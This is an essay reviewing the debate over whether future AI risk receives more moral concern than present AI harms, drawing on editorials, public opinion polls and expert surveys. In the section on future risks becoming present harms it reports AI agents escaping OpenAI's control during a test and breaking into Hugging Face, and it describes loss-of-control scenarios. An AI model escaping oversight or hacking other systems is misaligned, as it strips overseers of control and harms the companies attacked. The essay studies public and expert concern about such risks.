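# Moral concern about future AI risk and present AI harms: which weighs more, and why

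## The claim that future AI risk gets more moral concern than present harm

Debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) covers both present harms and future risk. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discriminatory decisions, fraud, deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) and lost privacy. Future risk is harm that AI has not yet caused and may never cause, from job loss to human extinction. Existential risk is the part of future risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Critics of the AI industry, many of them academics, claim that future risk gets more moral concern than present harms, meaning that people more readily judge that it is wrong or that someone ought to prevent it. One proposed explanation is construal level theory, a psychological theory of how distance changes thought. But it is unclear whether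 people do show more concern for future risk, since much of the survey evidence on the public points the other way.

### The Nature editorial and the replies to it

The dispute took its present shape in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded in mid-May that such warnings were science fiction presented as science, and that AI was already doing harm. At the end of May, senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

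In June the journal *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its two main reasons were that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to build AI and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The journal added that the race suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

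This complaint predates the editorial. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars disagreed about how likely superintelligence was but agreed that talk of it drew attention away from other matters. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute traces the same objection back two decades, to ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology.

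Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) develop the objection in more detail in the medical ethics paper *AI and the falling sky*. They list five harms that attention to existential risk pushes aside: algorithmic bias, "hallucinations" (false statements that an AI system presents as fact), the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. They cite a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses depending on a patient's race or gender, and a case in which a US federal court fined a lawyer $5,000 over a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. They also see a conflict of interest when technology leaders warn about a product they profit from. Their conclusion is milder than *Nature*'s, because they want people to take existential risk seriously alongside these other concerns.

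Jecker and colleagues offer little evidence that concern about future AI risk diverts attention from present harms. They cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 58% said that AI results can entrench bias and 55% said that AI tools could make fraud easier. These figures give little sign that scientists have lost interest in present harms, but they cover only the use of AI in research and don't show how these worries compare with concern about extinction.

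The same complaint returned in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and warned of catastrophe. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that data centres and AI weapons were being neglected. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, added that people who work in AI have mostly made bad predictions.

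Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editorial within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*, and the philosopher Huw Price later expanded the reply in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He starts from a rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before it can safely be ignored. His cautionary case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on the seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real figure near 1 in 100. A failure of AI could kill eight billion people, so Price looks for a stricter standard. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

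The rule is based on expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 in 10 million chance of eight billion deaths is an expected harm of 800 deaths. At 1 in 100, the engineers' figure for the shuttle, the expected harm is 80 million deaths.

The argument then depends on the probability. Price concedes that nobody can calculate it from past frequencies, but answers that the shuttle engineers had no large trials either, and that doing nothing is also a choice under uncertainty. He also considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can win an argument by imagining a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities experts claim for AI are far from tiny. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes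 human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen does not share the worry, and Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* dismisses all such percentages as guesswork.

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make two objections to this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. First, a poll of experts about an unprecedented event yields personal judgements, which don't have the same standing as frequencies from repeated trials. Second, once someone multiplies even a 1% chance by countless future generations, no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh the result. The second objection doesn't apply to Price's version, which needs to count only the people now alive. The first does, because he has nothing better than expert judgement to put into the multiplication.

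Price's rule gives a reason to take a small chance of disaster seriously now, but no reason to think that a present harm matters less. Price wants one community to deal with both. Brauner and Chan (2023) said much the same in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME*. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, had already called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

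### Three claims that critics run together

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend keeping the evaluation of a particular risk apart from the politics of risk. The editorial belongs largely to the politics, and the political complaint contains three claims:

- People feel more moral concern about future risk than about present harms.
- Institutions, meaning governments, companies and charities, give future risk more money, staff and rules.
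- Attention to existential risk reduces concern about present harms. This is the distraction hypothesis.

Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. The public can care mostly about fraud while charities mostly fund research on extinction, because a few donors decide where that money goes. News about extinction might lower concern about deepfakes but still leave it higher than concern about extinction, or it might raise concern about both.

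Among the critics, Loi and colleagues emphasize resources, citing grants for safety research. In the short companion piece *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues give the distraction hypothesis a psychological mechanism, a contrast effect that makes bias and lost privacy look trivial next to annihilation.

The claim about resources fits poorly with experience outside AI. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* rejects warnings of extinction from AI as sincere but wrong, yet it describes chronic neglect of catastrophic risks. In 2019, before COVID-19, an international report estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since 2009, and governments never carried out most of them. The suggested reason is that voters reward spending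 on relief more than spending on preparedness. Future risks have no general advantage in getting public money, so AI would have to be an exception for the claim to hold.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues give the distraction hypothesis its closest examination in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They reconstruct it as an argument from four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

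They accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute the rise to the release of ChatGPT, which also set off much of the worry about extinction. They also cite legislation in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They find the hypothesis largely unsupported, though they say some distraction may occur. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

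Their examples don't quite support that conclusion. Politicians passed laws against deepfakes while extinction was in the news, so any distraction was not total. But they might have passed more such laws had nobody mentioned extinction. The hypothesis is about cause and effect, and we can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

The ChatGPT example shows why that is a problem. Investment and talk of extinction rose together, and an observer might conclude that one caused the other when another event drove both. Researchers call this confounding, and it affects surveys too. If people who read a lot about extinction care less about biased algorithms, the reading may have changed their views, or they may already have differed from other people in age, politics or occupation.

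Random assignment removes that second possibility. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent a text to read before answering questions. Some might read about extinction and others about a neutral subject, and then everyone rates the same present harms. With enough respondents, the groups will be similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured. A difference in their answers then comes from the texts or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck alone would usually produce. Researchers have tested the distraction hypothesis this way. These experiments measure the reaction to one text over a few minutes, however, while the critics are complaining about years of headlines.

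### Why "future against present" is not a clean comparison

Random assignment balances the groups of people but not the texts they read, and a typical future risk differs from a typical present harm in far more than its date. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers who use the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mix at least four things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. They cite a writer who defines near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by what the technology can do.

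One example of the problem is how to weigh a hiring system that marks down women's applications today against a loss of control in 2050, in which AI systems would pursue goals their makers did not intend and nobody could correct them or switch them off.

| Difference | Biased hiring system today | Loss of control of AI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Now | Decades away |
| Technology | Already on sale | More capable than anything that exists |
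| Probability | Certain, where such a system is in use | Disputed, from negligible to above 10% |
| Evidence | Records, audits, court cases | Arguments, forecasts, laboratory tests |
| Number of victims | The applicants it marks down | Up to everyone alive |
| Loss to each victim | A job, income, standing | Life, or any say over the future |
| Who the victims are | Particular people, from a group that already faces discrimination | Humanity at large, including people not yet born |
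| Respondent's own stake | Depends on sex and on whether they are looking for work | Anyone who expects to be alive, or has children |
| Kind of wrong | Unfair treatment | Death or subjugation |
| Who is to blame | An employer and a software supplier | Developers, governments or nobody in particular |
| Reversibility | The employer can drop the system and pay compensation | Perhaps none |
| Remedy | Audits and discrimination law | Research, treaties, limits on development |
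| Vividness | A rejected applicant seldom learns the reason | Familiar from films, unknown from experience |
| Abstractness | One firm, one program, one decision | An unspecified system failing in an unspecified way |

Size and irreversibility favour concern about loss of control, while certainty and a clear culprit favour concern about the hiring system. It is hard to say which is more vivid. Psychologists might expect a present harm to be, but the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed repeatedly mentioned *The Terminator* as the public's picture of AI, and there is no equally famous film about software that screens job applications.

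A survey may therefore find more concern about loss of control only because people care about the number of victims, or less concern only because they discount what is uncertain. Neither result would tell us much about how time affects concern. To test that, researchers would need two texts that describe the same harm to the same people, with the same probability, and differ only in the date. Construal level theory needs this kind of test because it is about distance itself.

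The two groups also overlap. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that AI systems now in use could entrench inequality for a very long time, harming future people as well. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could erode democracy and leave a society unable to cope with existential threats. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as an AI escaping control, but admit that their charge of bias against such slower routes would need empirical research.

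Future risks can also become present harms. Algorithmic discrimination, now the standard example of a present harm, was once something researchers only anticipated. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, the damage was smaller than a reader of their work might have feared because those researchers exposed the bias early and argued against deploying systems that nobody could repair.

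The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) left OpenAI's control during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Events of this kind had long been hypothetical. Some writing on the subject remains sceptical. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, for example, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still finds cause for concern.

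### Concern, worry, priority and attention

The critics' complaint is about moral concern, which surveys seldom measure. Moral concern is the judgement that a harm is wrong or ought to be prevented. Worry is unease about what may happen, often to oneself. Priority is a ranking, which matters when money or time is short. Attention is how much people think, read and hear about something.

Worry, attention, priority and moral concern can differ within one person. A retired man may judge biased hiring a serious injustice but never worry about it, since he will not apply for a job again. He may lie awake over extinction, having seen three programmes about it that month, and still want his government to deal with fraud first. His worry and attention seem to support the critics' claim, but his priorities contradict it. Which issue gets more of his moral concern would remain unknown, because nobody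 asked him.

Most studies measure worry, usually by asking respondents how worried or concerned they are. In everyday English, "concerned" covers both fear and moral disapproval, so the answers mix the two. Worry also depends on how likely respondents think the harm is. Someone who thinks extinction would be the worst thing imaginable but will not happen can truthfully answer "not at all worried".

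Studies also use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to a common unit, the effect size d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. Suppose respondents rate their concern about biased hiring from 1 to 7. Those who first read about extinction average 4.6, those who read a neutral text average 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.6. The difference is 0.4, so d = 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25.

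Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A d of 0.25 is hard to notice in daily life. If answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the text made no difference. An experiment needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A smaller experiment may find no distraction because it had too few people to detect it.

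## What surveys of the public show

Opinion polls are the most direct evidence on whether people feel more moral concern about future AI risk than about present harms, though most measure worry, likelihood or priority rather than moral concern. The public usually ranks nearer, more familiar harms well above extinction. Most of the polls cover only the United States.

### Polls since the incidents of summer 2026

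ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 US adults from 9 to 13 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share who saw a "high risk" of several possible consequences of the growth of AI: 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality, and 33% for human extinction. More Democrats (40%) than Republicans (24%) saw a high risk of extinction, but it ranked last in both parties.

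The poll does not quite compare present harms with future risk. By October AI agents had certainly hacked a company, but mass job loss and extinction were still forecasts, and they differed greatly in plausibility. The phrase "high risk" is also ambiguous. Most people probably take it to mean "likely". If so, the poll shows that the public thinks hacking is more probable than extinction, which few people would dispute. But a respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call the risk low, or alarmingly high given what is at stake.

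A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September came closer to the comparison the critics have in mind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. People already use AI to harm others, for example through fraud and deepfakes, whereas an AI that turns on people on its own is the usual picture of a future catastrophe.

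The gap disappears in a poll about the duties of government. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that in October about eight in 10 US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the country's workforce. A truck driver in Minnesota told AP that he worried most about job losses, including his own, and then brought up *The Terminator*. Respondents could rate both aims highly, so the question did not make them choose between the two.

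The incidents seem to have changed public opinion less than the headlines might suggest. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a three-point change. In the same poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, but "serious harm" can mean anything from fraud to extinction.

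There is no good series of polls on extinction because pollsters keep changing the question. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilization. On 13–15 September 2026, just after the Anthropic resignation, the British polling firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults about AI destroying humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total of 63% is close to the 2023 figure, but the match may be a coincidence because "could threaten" and "moderate risk" mean different things.

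Concern about everyday harm was already high before the summer. In a mid-March Quinnipiac University phone poll of 1,397 US adults, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). In the same poll, 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up 14 points. In an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 63% said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation in the US.

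The Quinnipiac increases came in a period when warnings of extinction were common, which is awkward for the distraction hypothesis but doesn't refute it.

### AI among other public problems

Most of these polls ask only about AI, and a respondent can be worried about AI yet go months without thinking about it. To learn how much it matters, pollsters have to compare it with people's other concerns.

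In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed representative samples of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at the foundation, report the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Without prompting, respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and women and people on lower incomes were the most concerned about its effects.

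The same paper notes that in various polls, including the foundation's own, about 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control of AI, and that this figure has held steady. The two findings are compatible, since people can worry about a risk without making it a priority.

A US poll shows the same split within individual respondents. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Only about 2% did both, so most of the few voters who prioritized AI apparently did so for other reasons.

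Jain's conclusion that almost nobody seems too concerned may be too strong. Voters may think of "issues" as matters on which the parties differ, and AP found that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI. They may also expect extinction only in the distant future, or call it "likely" without having thought about it much. The poll does establish that a belief in extinction from AI rarely becomes a political priority.

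Trippenbach and colleagues also used trends in online searches to measure public attention. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, despite the 2023 open letter, the statement on extinction signed by laboratory heads and an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. If that coverage caused the rise, a present harm to identifiable people increased interest in regulation, which years of warnings about the future had not done. Search counts are a crude measure, however, because people who hear about extinction on the news have little reason to search for the phrase.

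The paper is meant to persuade campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, so the low ranking of AI helps its case. But The Argument's 6% figure suggests the ranking is about right, at least for the United States.

### Oneself, one's country and future generations

One survey does show concern rising with distance. The Sentience Institute, a US research group, runs a survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) on nationally representative samples of US adults. It includes three statements that begin "Robots/AIs may be harmful to" and differ in who the victims are. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, report how many people agreed with each:

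| "Robots/AIs may be harmful to..." | 2021 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% | +8.0 |
| people in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% | +5.9 |
| future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% | +5.5 |

More people thought AI might harm future generations than thought it might harm them personally, by 18.5 percentage points in 2021 and 16 in 2023. The percentages count everyone who agreed at least somewhat and leave out those with no opinion. Much of the survey is about sentient AI, meaning machines with feelings, so some respondents may have been thinking of machines that do not exist yet.

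The 2023 figures are the latest available for the separate statements. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes another wave, from November and December 2024, but combines the questions about threat into a single index, which hides any difference between the perceived threat to oneself and to future generations. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave that the institute ran in 2025 but gives no results.

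Psychological distance is one possible reason for the gradient, since fellow citizens are socially further away than oneself and future generations are further away in time. If so, the effect comes mostly from social distance. In 2021, 13.8 points of the 18.5-point gap between "me personally" and future generations lay between "me personally" and "people in the USA", and only 4.7 between people in the USA and future generations. The split was similar in 2023, at 11.7 and 4.3 points.

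The same pattern could arise from the number of people in each group, whatever people feel about distance. Anyone who lives in the United States and believes that AI may harm them must, to be consistent, believe that it may harm people in the United States. But someone with a secure pension can think that AI will hurt truck drivers but not him. The figure for the country should therefore be at least as high as the figure for oneself. This argument does not apply to future generations, which do not include the present one, but they may include many more people and have far more time in which something could go wrong.

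A third possibility is that people tend to rate their own chance of misfortune as below average, which would lower the answers for "me personally". That would not explain why the answers for future generations are higher than those for the country.

The statements are also about whether harm may happen, and a person can agree that future generations may be harmed while caring mainly about people alive today. The gradient is therefore weak evidence about moral concern, even if distance explains part of the gradient.

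### Worry about one's own job and about other people's

Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, examines in more detail the gap between the effects people expect AI to have on themselves and on others. He published the analysis in July 2026 for the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, but the data come from a Pew Research Center survey of 12–18 December 2022, within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. Pew asked US adults whether AI would have a major, minor or no impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, and then asked the same question about the respondents themselves.

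Among roughly 5,100 employed respondents with complete answers, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, and 39.5% expected it to have one on themselves. Ford treats these answers as concern, but Pew asked only about "impact", and a worker may expect AI to improve her job.

He warns that the gap does not prove bias. Nobody knows how many workers AI will affect, so an analyst cannot say that workers are too optimistic about themselves. Suppose that over 20 years AI transforms the jobs of 40 workers out of 100, and that all the workers know whether they will be among the 40. Then 40% will say that AI will have a major impact on them, and 70% or more may say the same about workers generally, because 40% of jobs is a lot. The gap would be 30 points or more even though nobody was wrong.

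To get around this, Ford looks at how the gap varies with experience. He compares people who said they used AI several times a day or almost constantly with lighter users, after weighting the two groups to match on age, income, industry and other traits. Among workers who expected a major impact on workers generally, 59% of heavy users and 49% of light users also expected a major impact on themselves. Among workers who did not expect a major general impact, about 9% of each group expected one on themselves.

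He argues that this fits a salience explanation, in which using AI makes its effect on one's own work easier to imagine. He reasons that heavy users would be more complacent if people were reassuring themselves, because they have seen what the tools get wrong, and that experience would make no difference if the gap came from a fixed habit of thinking oneself luckier than others.

Ford acknowledges another possible explanation for the result. Heavy users may hold jobs that AI is more likely to change, and his data group jobs only by broad industry. People who already expected AI to reach their work may also have started using it sooner. Because workers were not randomly assigned to use AI, the comparison cannot show whether the use or the expectation came first.

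People are still more likely to say AI is bad for society than bad for them personally, though the gap is smaller in the latest poll. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. In the AIMS survey, too, agreement rose most between 2021 and 2023 on the statement about personal harm, as one would expect if AI was becoming a more ordinary part of people's lives. However, the gap in AIMS narrowed by only 2.5 points, which could be sampling error, and the ABC and Pew questions are too different to show a trend.

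### How the question changes the answer

Poll estimates of the share of Americans who take extinction from AI seriously range from a small minority to a large majority. Much of that variation comes from what pollsters ask people to do.

| What respondents do | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | YouGov, July 2023, in Kestin and Soares | 70% agree |
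| Say whether AI could threaten civilization | Ipsos, May 2023, in Reuters | 61% say it could |
| Agree or disagree that AI is likely to cause extinction | AIMS supplement, 2023, in Anthis and colleagues | 47.9% agree |
| Rate the risk that AI destroys humanity | Public First, September 2026, in The Blaze | 37% say significant or almost certain |
| Rate the risk of extinction alongside other AI risks | Ipsos, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH | 33% say high |
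| Say whether extinction from AI is likely | The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain | 27% say likely |
| Name their two top political issues | The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain | 6% name AI |

The 70% comes from a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites it as a benchmark for its own survey of a lecture audience. Voters read a statement that laboratory heads had signed two months earlier, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

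That wording makes agreement easy. It puts AI next to two widely recognized dangers, agreeing requires no sacrifice, and people answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. It also leaves open whether extinction matters more than fraud or bias, because a respondent can want all of them to be priorities. Even so, when a student association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40% agreed.

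Response options matter when comparing polls on extinction risk. In the AIMS supplement, which the Sentience Institute ran between May and July 2023 with questions framed around risk and safety, 47.9% of adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Three years later, only 27% of registered voters polled by The Argument called extinction likely. This difference does not establish that Americans became less worried, because AIMS counted people who only somewhat agreed and the two polls drew on different populations.

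The supplement also measured concern separately from likelihood, and 51.5% said they were concerned about extinction from AI. So at least a few people were concerned about it without agreeing that it was likely, which makes sense for a harm of that size.

Asking people to rate several risks, as the October poll did, gives a fairer comparison because everyone uses the same scale for each item. The weakness is that a worried respondent can rate everything "high". Ranking makes respondents choose, but the result depends on what else is on the list. AI ranks low when the list includes war and unemployment, and much of the concern about AI is itself concern about unemployment. A voter who fears losing her job to software may name "jobs" or "the economy" as her top issue and so not be counted in the 6%.

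Survey results also depend on how participants are recruited. In the 2024 AIMS wave, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questions to 1,099 people recruited through Ipsos to match the US census and to 1,510 people from Prolific, an online platform that academics often use to recruit participants. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 82% of the items. Prolific users perceived less threat from AI, averaging 4.47 on the index, compared with 4.72 in the Ipsos sample. Adjusting for age, income, politics and experience with AI did not remove the difference. Academic studies that use such platforms may therefore underestimate how worried the public is.

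### Moral judgement with size and probability held equal

None of these polls measures how wrong people think a harm is while keeping its size and probability the same. AP's question about what the government should ensure and the statement about a global priority come closest, since both concern what somebody ought to do. But keeping AI under human control might save every life on Earth, while protecting the workforce saves livelihoods. When equal numbers of people call these aims highly important, they may be giving extra weight to the nearer harm or may think loss of control much less likely, and the answers are the same in either case.

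The low ratings for extinction have the same problem, because a respondent who calls it a low risk may still think it is the worst harm on the list.

A pollster could isolate the effect of time by telling half of a sample that a fault in a medical AI system has a certain chance of denying treatment to 1,000 patients this year, and the other half that it has the same chance of denying treatment to 1,000 patients in 2056. Both groups would then say how wrong it would be to let this happen and how much the government should spend to prevent it. Some respondents would doubt the stated chance of harm in 2056 because they expect problems to get fixed over 30 years, so the pollster would also have to ask all respondents how likely they thought the harm was.

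## What surveys of AI researchers and risk specialists show

The critics' complaint is largely about people inside the field, so the public's low ranking of extinction only partly addresses it. Surveys of people in the field show very different views among specialists in AI risk and AI researchers in general. The specialists think that several kinds of AI harm each have a 10% to 20% chance of becoming a catastrophe by 2030, while the researchers rarely name extinction as their greatest worry.

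### Catastrophe within five years

The specialists' estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing the others' answers and written reasons. Anonymity reduces the influence of well-known experts, and the reasons help people who misread a question to correct themselves. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

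The experts rated 24 risks, including present harms, such as unfair discrimination and loss of privacy, and future risks, such as mass harm from AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk in their area of expertise, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by late 2030. An expert who put 10 points on negligible, 10 on minor, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic was giving a 20% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.4.

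The threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction: more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

Under "business as usual", in which governments and organizations add no new safeguards against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. These five had the highest average severity:

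| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI that could cause mass harm, for example through deception or weapons design) | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
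| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The intervals show roughly how much the averages might change with a different group of similar experts, but not how far the experts might be from the truth. The five severity scores are so close that their order means little.

Average severity also counts moderate harm, which is how false information made the top five with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment, in which systems act against human goals, had a higher chance of catastrophe, about 17%, but a lower average severity. False information is already causing harm, and people already use AI in cyberattacks, so the top five are not all future risks.

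Neither discrimination nor loss of privacy was in the top five. In a second scenario, where governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts still gave dangerous capabilities a 12% chance of catastrophe, but put discrimination and loss of privacy between 5% and 10%.

Part of the reason is the severity scale. Discrimination counted as catastrophic only if it amounted to systemic oppression across the world, and loss of privacy only if it meant something like a total surveillance state. A data breach affecting more than a million people counted as severe. One expert expected biased AI in hiring, credit, healthcare and criminal justice to harm millions of people, and gave discrimination 70 points for substantial harm, 30 for severe and none for catastrophic. This expert was certain of widespread harm, but the rating adds nothing to the estimated chance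 of catastrophe.

All the experts, whatever their specialty, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first (26.8%), ahead of power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). Discrimination and privacy were again outside the top five. One expert chose unequal performance across groups, saying that AI was already causing this harm and that no speculative breakthrough was needed.

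The study's responsibility ratings are the part closest to moral concern. The experts rated how responsible each kind of organization was for dealing with each risk, based on its obligation and ability to act and its part in causing the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all 24 risks, so the experts held them responsible for dealing with present harms too. But an organization can be fully responsible for a minor problem, so these ratings don't show which harms the experts thought were worse.

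These specialists see a substantial chance of catastrophe before the end of 2030. The team chose the five-year horizon, so the experts may expect even worse harm later. If they are more concerned about weapons than about biased hiring, expected harm is a simpler explanation than distance in time, which is unlikely to be the main reason.

The experts' probabilities may be too high. Nearly all of the panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years, some had nominated themselves, and each expert judged severity only in areas they knew. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities therefore comes from people who know that subject well, and people who think a danger is trivial seldom specialize in it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions,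 do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though the threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths.

### The one thing that worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London, covered a broader group. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed a random sample of 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint server since 2020. They analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

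One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

Karanam, who co-wrote the survey, drew a broad conclusion from this in an article for general readers, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Her answer was "Our survey suggests not". But researchers, like the public, can rank a risk low and still be strongly concerned about it.

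The present harms that critics raise most did not come up much more often than existential risk. Bias appeared in 4.5% of answers, privacy in 4.0% and fraud in 0.9%. Every figure is low because respondents could name anything, so their answers spread across many topics.

The total also depends on how the categories are divided. The team counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together, the four total at most 10.4%, since one answer could fall into several categories and some answers were about today's systems. Misinformation, bias, privacy, inaccuracy and fraud likewise total at most 22.2%. Present harms still have the larger total, but the gap is much smaller than the 3% figure implies.

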